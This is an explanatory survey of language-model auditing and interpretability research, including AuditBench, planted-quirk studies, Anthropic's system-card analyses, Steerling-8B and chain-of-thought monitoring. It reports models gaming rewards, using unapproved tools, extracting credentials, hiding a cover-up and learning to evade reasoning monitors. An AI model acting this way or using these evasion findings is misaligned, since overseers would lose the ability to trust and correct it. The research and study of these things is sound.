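AuditBench covers 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess to it, using either a milder or a stronger method.

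The investigator was an AI agent, so each investigation could be repeated 16 times. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, then showed the agent all the results. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model continued pieces of raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when the tool chose the opening words of the target's replies. The same three techniques did not help without the second model, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

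Internal tools did worse than these, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder method against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. Adding "honesty" directions to the model's activations reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the altered model often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

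Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. With chat alone, the agent failed in 15 of 16 runs to detect that a model had been trained to criticise AI regulation. With an autoencoder, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and found the fault in 8 runs. The autoencoder therefore helped find a fault that chat alone usually missed, but choosing the opening words of the model's replies worked better, succeeding in 15 runs.

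The agent also missed useful clues. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code to pass the specific tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and did not identify the fault. A more capable investigator might have recognized the clue, so AuditBench measures the agent's skill as well as the tool's usefulness.

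No tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

### How much can a tool add to ten examples?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a narrower test to measure how much information a tool's output contains. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that each depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one tool's analysis of them, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

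The researchers also controlled what a model would reveal about itself. They trained some models to explain their true rule, some to explain a false one confidently, and some only to answer yes or no. This matters because a tool adds nothing if the model's own explanation already gives away the rule. Zhong and colleagues express this as a limit on the improvement in accuracy:

$$0\le \text{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

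$\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. $D$ is the set of ten examples, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. $I$ is how much the tool's output adds to what someone with all the other information already knows about the decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. If the tool adds 0.02 units of information (measured with natural logarithms), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points, and if its output only repeats the explanation, accuracy cannot rise.

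| Information given to the agent | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's own explanation was truthful, it helped more than any other tool. Otherwise, relevance patching helped most. This method estimates how strongly each input affects the decision by passing credit back through the network. It is a form of feature attribution, related to the gradients used to make heat maps. Autoencoders and circuit tracing, which aim to explain more of the computation, did not reliably help.

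Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' outputs to find out why. Whether an input fell under the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in the autoencoders' scores. The autoencoders mostly described what was in the question, such as a car's colour, rather than whether the model used it. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching. After 78 experiments, it had raised accuracy by one or two percentage points.

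The rules in this test depend on a few named inputs, which gives an advantage to a method that scores inputs. A fault such as secretly favouring one country has no list of inputs to score, so the result is a weaker guide to that kind of investigation.

### Planted faults can be too easy to find, or too hard

Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model brief extra training on a single theme. This can leave an obvious trace, because the theme becomes active even when the conversation is about something else. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation.

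In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to instill each quirk and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

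The oracles helped an investigator identify the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers instead trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk, and to 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. A tool that succeeds on an ordinary model organism could therefore fail on a real fault of the same kind and strength.

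The best results also usually required comparing the model's activations with those of a version without the quirk. Developers of commercial models often have no such version, because a fault may have been developing throughout training.

Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. For instance, some models trained to make yes-or-no decisions could no longer give reasons, so an investigator learned nothing by asking for them. Across 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food or submarines, a tool that translates activations into likely next words worked better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore still work on an undamaged one.

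Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the trained model's weights with the original's, which preserves more of the model's abilities while keeping much of the planted behaviour. Training a model not to confess also makes a planted fault harder to find, and an accidental fault may not involve such training. These effects work in opposite directions, so the success rate on planted faults cannot simply be adjusted up or down to estimate the rate on accidental ones.

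### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that examine a model's internals on unexpected behaviour that no one had deliberately planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, was asked about some code and usually gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. The function's two settings were named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum.

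An AI agent investigated by editing the prompt. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, but in only one when the names were changed to "a" and "b". The model had evidently taken a shortcut, relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. The agent found this by testing alone, and a complete investigation of this kind cost about $1.90.

Karvonen and colleagues then turned such findings into a prediction task. Other AI agents read a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of these tools helped, and across the settings tested on Gemma, adding them changed AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004.

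The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the plain-language descriptions included that link in 0.6% of cases. Planted quirks often produce a noticeable stray theme, but these behaviours did not, because their cause was an ordinary part of the conversation.

The researchers let the tools read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The study is therefore not evidence against activation patching and similar methods, which are better suited to finding causes. It shows that reading activations added nothing on questions that a quick test could settle.

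Karvonen and colleagues used four published cases to check whether internal tools are most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody would have thought of, as supporters of these tools often argue. In one case, a model answered English questions in Russian because someone had translated the questions in its training data but not the answers. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models whose training predated the publication. In every case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that choosing between plausible explanations may be harder than thinking of them.

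### Probes and features as alarms

Internal methods can be useful without explaining a model. For example, developers can train a probe to recognise a known danger and alert them when it appears. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A probe learns directly from examples of the danger, whereas an autoencoder may not have a feature that matches it.

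Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview using autoencoder features linked to concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It regularly sampled records of the model's training and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. The system card (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes more than thirty pages of internal analysis.

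Even a good alarm with that threshold produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million training episodes contain serious misconduct, and the alarm catches 90 of them but also goes off in 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,090 episodes, and fewer than 1% of those contain serious misconduct. Anthropic dealt with this by having Claude sort the flagged records into groups and discard the innocent ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

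Anthropic found several problems through the alarms. In one episode, the model searched the computer's files and found the criteria for grading its work. In another, it couldn't finish a task with the tools provided, so it found an unapproved way to run commands. In a third, a mistake in the training set-up had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt was active as the model planned this. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions. It sometimes corrected training problems the alarms revealed.

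These are among the best examples of interpretability finding real faults in a commercial model. But the model's actions were visible in the written records each time, so the alarms mainly helped Anthropic choose which records to read. A language model reading them might have picked out the same records.

### What internal analysis added to the system cards

Anthropic already knew from written records that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task. In one case, the model lacked the credentials to sign some code and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the attempt. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented the action as risky and went ahead anyway, which is more worrying than an innocent mistake.

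The evidence could also be reassuring. In another case, the model ran a search that was too broad and found an answer it was not supposed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. The model then used the answer and hid that it had done so, but the cover-up was already visible in its written reasoning, where it said it wanted its margin of error to look "tight but not implausibly tight".

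Changing a feature did not always have the effect its name suggested. When Anthropic strengthened the "unsafe code" feature, the model searched for credentials less, because it more often refused the task. Weakening the feature also reduced these searches, because the model stuck to ordinary methods. A developer who assumed the feature caused the bad behaviour would have misunderstood it.

Anthropic also tried to find out why some kinds of misconduct became more common during training, but struggled to trace the change to particular features. In some cases it had more success searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misconduct, which led to examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

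Internal analysis was most informative about whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and applied it to conversations from automated safety tests. In 7.6% of the model's turns, the descriptions showed signs that it recognised a test, usually without any mention in its text. Another 9.4% were unclear. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real work inside the company showed such signs, so false alarms seem to be rare in ordinary use.

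But the descriptions can include invented details, and a separate probe for test awareness agreed with them only weakly. Anthropic therefore also suppressed directions linked to test awareness in an earlier version of the model and repeated the safety tests. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by helping people with harmful requests, but still less often than two previous Claude models did without any suppression.

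This is the clearest case here of internal analysis changing how test results should be interpreted. Ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and repeating them would not have revealed this. But the correction was modest and did not overturn Anthropic's comparison with its older models.

Later cards show a similar division of labour between testing and internal analysis. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that the model sometimes still took reckless actions, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware they were wrong. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating was based on what models had done rather than on a discovery about their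 internal workings.

### Where the effort should go

Some researchers expect interpretability to become a dependable check on advanced models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The main argument for such a check is that a model could behave well in tests for the wrong reasons and then act differently in use. Barez and colleagues consider standard behavioural safeguards too weak against this kind of deception. The test-awareness experiment supports the argument on a small scale, since Anthropic could not have run it using the model's text alone.

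Nobody can confirm an interpretability tool's answer in the cases where it would matter most. Karvonen and colleagues therefore want tools tested first on questions with known answers. A tool that fails on those is less believable on questions whose answers can't be confirmed, although it could still be useful for something that prompts cannot test.

Others would judge the field only by practical tasks, an approach that Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team was adopting it. Zhong and colleagues' benchmark shows that, in a fair test, the internal method has to beat someone who has the same examples and the model's own explanation. By that standard, simple methods such as probes and relevance patching have a better record than attempts to describe a model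 completely. However, a strict focus on current tasks could end research that needs many years to produce results.

A third group would move funding away from mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work had produced little insight into how AI systems behave, and that researchers should study models' high-level properties instead of their smallest parts. AuditBench gives this view some support, because generating better prompts raised the success rate by up to 22 percentage points, more than any internal tool did. But neither prompts nor internal tools helped much on the models that were hardest to audit. Moving money from interpretability to prompting would help investigators find faults that models reveal fairly easily, but would still leave them without a good method for finding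 the rest.

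## Can a language model be built to be transparent?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to read models trained only to perform well. Some developers have instead changed the design or the training so that people can read part of the computation from the start. The company Guide Labs routes its model's predictions through a layer of named concepts. OpenAI researchers have trained small models in which nearly all the connections between neurons are missing. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, which people can read, although developers adopted the practice mainly to get better answers.

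### A dictionary of 33,732 concepts

The concept bottleneck for knee X-rays needed only ten concepts. A language model can write about almost anything, so Guide Labs had to build a much larger dictionary of concepts before it could train its model, Steerling-8B. The company released the base model in February 2026 and a full technical paper in August. Madsen and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Guide Labs and so have a stake in the results.

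Researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the resulting dictionary of names to label the roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

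The dictionary has 33,732 labels, of which about 33,600 describe content, most often in science. Around 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and eight concern alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The dictionary is therefore much better at identifying a passage's topic than the model's goal. A model that flatters its user while discussing a business plan might activate the same business concepts as an honest one.

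Madsen and colleagues tested whether the names make sense by showing people lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. For 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and found the list incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated how well several candidate names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

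| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The dictionary's own name | 3.98 |
| A name written by another person | 3.50 |
| The name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| The name of a neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

So the automatic names were at least as good as human ones. The word lists came from labelled text, though, so the ratings show that the dictionary makes sense but not whether Steerling-8B uses a concept the way its name suggests.

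### An exact split of every score

Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next one. Otherwise, most of it is a standard transformer. After 32 layers, it has a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, for each position. A standard model would combine $h$ with a fixed list $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first divides $h$ into three parts:

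$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how active named concept $i$ is, and $K_i$ is the direction the model has learned for that concept. The second sum does the same for unknown concepts, which the model develops during training without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, the score for each token splits in the same way:

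$$\text{score}(y)=s_{\text{named}}+s_{\text{unknown}}+s_{\text{rest}},\qquad s_{\text{named}}=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)$$

The unknown concepts' part has the same form as the named concepts' part, and the remainder's part is $\varepsilon\cdot W_y$.

Suppose the model is completing a sentence about a patient, and "insulin" gets a score of 8.5. A named concept for diabetes might contribute 3.0, a clinical tone 0.5, unknown concepts 4.0 and the remainder 1.0. If a developer switches off the diabetes concept at this final step and leaves the other terms alone, the score falls by exactly 3.0. The developer can calculate this effect without the sampling that LIME and SHAP use to estimate it.

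The three parts would add up to the score even if every concept had the wrong name, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. SHAP's shares and the corrected replacement models behind attribution graphs match the original model for a similar reason. Any assurance that Steerling-8B's concepts mean something therefore has to come from its training.

Training penalises the model for missing a passage's labelled concepts and for overlap between the named and unknown concepts. It also adjusts the unknown concepts to represent what the named ones leave out. It randomly deletes some of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

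The labels say only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage. To compare its guesses for individual tokens with such a label, the model combines them:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

If the model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, the passage gets a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. A high probability at one token is enough to satisfy the passage's label, even if it is the wrong token, so a concept being active at a particular word doesn't mean that training checked that word. The company did use labels for individual tokens in a short extra phase that taught the model to respond to its concepts.

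### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports that over 84% of each token's prediction comes from the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues put the share at 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after they trained it to follow instructions. They calculate it as

$$\frac{|s_{\text{named}}|+|s_{\text{unknown}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}|+|s_{\text{unknown}}|+|s_{\text{rest}}|}$$

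These percentages combine named and unknown concepts, so they don't show how much passes through the named concepts alone. The model has 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many as named ones, and for each token it can use up to 128 of them alongside 32 named ones. In the insulin example, the concept layer's share is 7.5 out of 8.5, or 88%, but the named concepts account for only 41%.

The formula also doesn't account for whether each part raises or lowers the score. Suppose the named concepts add 3.5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 3.0 and the remainder adds 1.0. The concept layer's share is still 87%, although the remainder contributes 1.0 of the final 1.5.

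People have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, as they do the features of a sparse autoencoder, so part of this built-in explanation is post hoc. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* compares named and unknown concepts on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's internal representations. Named concepts typically score 0.35 to 0.45 and unknown ones 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups overlap considerably.

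Even a named concept may encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, a kind of leakage that also affects concept bottlenecks for images. To limit leakage, they replaced the model's own concept guesses with the true labels about half the time in the later part of its main training run. In a smaller test, another language model rated how well the concepts matched the words they promoted. The rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when no guesses were replaced, compared with about 3.7 otherwise.

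The model has no true labels when people use it, so the team phased them out in the last part of the base model's training. The finished model's concepts still scored 3.77. But after instruction training, the measure of overlap between named and unknown concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which suggests that the two groups had become less distinct.

The directions can also affect words unrelated to their concepts. When researchers tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting it, publishing words became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The researchers had to add a rule that lowers the scores of words associated with the concept and leaves other scores unchanged.

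### What the concept layer costs

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called transparency a "fixed tax" in an earlier post from the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained models of three sizes with and without a concept layer, and the two versions improved at similar rates. Their formula had no remainder term, so every prediction had to go through the concepts.

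Steerling-8B kept a remainder because smaller models performed worse without one. In tests on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, those trained without a remainder scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while those trained with one scored 36%. Guide Labs found that deleting the remainder from the trained Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because a model can learn better with an unexplained channel available and still need little of it by the end of training.

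Madsen and colleagues studied the cost more systematically by training small models, with and without the layer, on computing budgets that spanned a factor of about 1,000. They did this for both masked and next-token models. They then fitted the loss to the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72. The researchers conclude that the concept layer raises the loss by the same small amount regardless of scale.

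The evidence for a fixed penalty is weaker than the close prediction suggests. The dictionary is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest models most, which makes the gains from scaling look unusually large. For masked models, the fitted $L_\infty$ is 1.94 with the layer and 2.66 without it. Taken literally, that would mean a large enough model predicts better with the layer, but the 90% confidence interval for the 1.94 estimate runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. The direct test would be to compare Steerling-8B with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept layer, but Madsen and colleagues compare it with models from other groups.

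| Model | Base model, average of 7 tests | After instruction training, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower. The researchers estimate that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which could account for some or all of the gap. After instruction training, which makes a model usable as an assistant, the other models average 45.4 and Steerling-8B scores 26% lower. All the models compared are small and date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how much a concept layer would reduce the performance of a leading model today.

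*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys five kinds of transparent design and lists a trade-off for each. Forcing a model to use human concepts can impose an "alignment tax", because the concepts may leave out information the task requires. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace fixed connections with curves that people can plot, often train less stably and perform worse than standard networks as they grow. Another design, which builds representations from a learned codebook, has worked on relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks.

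The survey nevertheless takes recent designs as evidence that large models can be both readable and competitive. It classes models with an unexplained side channel as transparent designs that give up some fidelity to gain ability. Steerling-8B fits this description because its remainder is such a channel.

### Could a concept layer expose a fault?

The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. The transformer beneath it, with about 96% of the parameters, determines which concepts are activated, and nobody can directly read how it does so. If the model wrongly infers that a user is a child, for example, a reader might see concepts for schooling and simple explanation but not the inference that activated them. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. Their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, not every neuron.

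A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to produce the expected concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, where their contributions are part of the score. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which could compute an answer in some other way and then activate concepts that fit it.

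Attempts to steer the model suggest that the earlier layers did not automatically use the concepts. Near the end of the main training run, the researchers added concept directions to those layers to make the model write about chosen subjects. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strong the added directions were. The company then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the average presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2.

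Steerling-8B has a clearer advantage in showing which words in a prompt mattered. Unlike the models that SHAP tests on impossible inputs, Steerling-8B was given masked tokens throughout its training, so a prompt with a hidden word resembles its training data. The company's method moves gradually from the mask to the real word and adds up the effects on the score. Training includes only the two ends of that path, not half-masked words, so a developer who needs certainty would do better to mask the word completely and rerun the model.

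Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows how a developer might repair a fault. When a prompt leads the model to give instructions for making explosives, the developer looks up the concepts behind the output and suppresses them. This could be quicker than retraining, but anyone could already tell the output was dangerous by reading it.

Madsen and colleagues also describe faults in their own model. Its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall about halfway through the main training run, and it was poor at mathematics and programming. They discovered these problems from benchmark scores, which they compared with the training schedule and the data to trace the first problem to hiding too many tokens and the second to a shortage of relevant text. They found a third problem, a late rise in overlap between named and unknown concepts, by using a measure of the concept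 layer, but that fault was in the layer itself.

None of this tests whether an investigator would find more hidden faults in Steerling-8B than in an ordinary model examined with probes or autoencoders. Madsen and colleagues measure transparency by concept recognition, overlap, the share of the score and the match between names and words. All four measures improve with scale, but three closely follow what the training rewards, and none counts the faults an investigator finds.

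### Transformers with most of their connections removed

Another way to make a language model readable is to simplify the network itself. In a standard transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so even a simple behaviour can involve thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections.

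They did this by setting all but the largest weights in the network to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The network had to learn to predict text with the remaining connections, so it could not spread each computation as widely as a standard model does.

The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when they replaced the activity of everything else with its average value. When sparse and standard models had equal loss on ordinary text, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

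One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can follow this circuit from beginning to end, as they could a scorecard.

The researchers found a fault in the model by studying another circuit. The model measured how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth, and they confirmed that it did. Testing the model on long lists would have revealed the same mistake, but the researchers knew from the circuit which test to run and could explain the result.

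Sparse models require far more computing power than a concept layer does. The OpenAI team estimates that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as standard models of similar ability. The team also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey that strong sparsity can make training harder and reduce what a model can express.

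People could still miss a fault in the rest of the network. Each circuit explains one task on one set of prompts, and the researchers left much of even these small models unexplained. A harmful response to a rare phrase would remain hidden unless someone chose a task that included the phrase. The comparison with standard models also measured circuit size, which should affect how easily people find faults, but it did not count the faults.

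The team has begun training sparse models alongside existing ones, with connections that translate the activity of one into the other. This might eventually avoid having to build a large sparse model from scratch. But the sparse model would then be an explanation of a separate opaque model and, like other after-the-fact explanations, might not be faithful to it.

### Why hard problems may need written reasoning

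Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before the answer. Madsen and colleagues do not count this as built-in transparency, because nothing in ordinary training makes the text match the computation behind the answer. For hard problems, though, the structure of a transformer may link the text to that computation.

In a transformer, each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current token and earlier ones, but it cannot send its result back down. A model with 40 layers can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last before it produces a token. If a problem needs 500 such steps, the model has to save intermediate results and start again from the bottom layer. A standard transformer can do this only by writing a token and reading it back.

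*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, uses this argument to explain why written reasoning could help people supervise AI. A model that needs the text as working memory cannot simply leave out the important parts. But a layer can do many things in parallel, and some problems that look long have short solutions, so nobody can say exactly when a task forces a model to write out its reasoning. A model could also use ordinary words as a private code.

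Written text can carry much less information from one reasoning step to the next than a model's hidden states can. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Developers therefore have a reason to let models pass hidden states forward directly. Hao and colleagues at Meta did this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), in which a model's last hidden state becomes its next input. Such a model can reason for many steps without writing anything, so following its reasoning would require probes and other tools of mechanistic interpretability.

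### What the written reasoning leaves out

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can omit the real reason for its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

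They also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. The argument about working memory mostly doesn't apply to these tasks, because a model can follow a hint in very few steps without writing it down.

Monitors have done better on longer tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to check another for cheating on programming problems. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the other model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it had only the actions and final answers. The reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat.

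The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor spotted such a plan. The model cheated less at first, but under strong enough pressure it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plans. Developers can therefore destroy this form of transparency by using it as a training signal. The same risk applies to a concept layer if a developer rewards a model for keeping its "deception" concept inactive.

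*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested models on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. The models could hide their intentions only with considerable help, such as detailed human instructions or training aimed at evading the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found across a wider range of tests that monitors usually did better with the reasoning than with actions and answers alone, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

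These experiments mostly compare reading the reasoning with not reading it, so they do not show whether a monitor with the text would outperform an investigator with access to the model's activations. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to that comparison because it used both methods on the same model. The written reasoning revealed a cover-up, but internal analysis also detected that the model had recognised a safety test, which seldom appeared in the text. Recognising a test takes little working memory, so it is the kind of thought a model can most easily leave out of its written reasoning.
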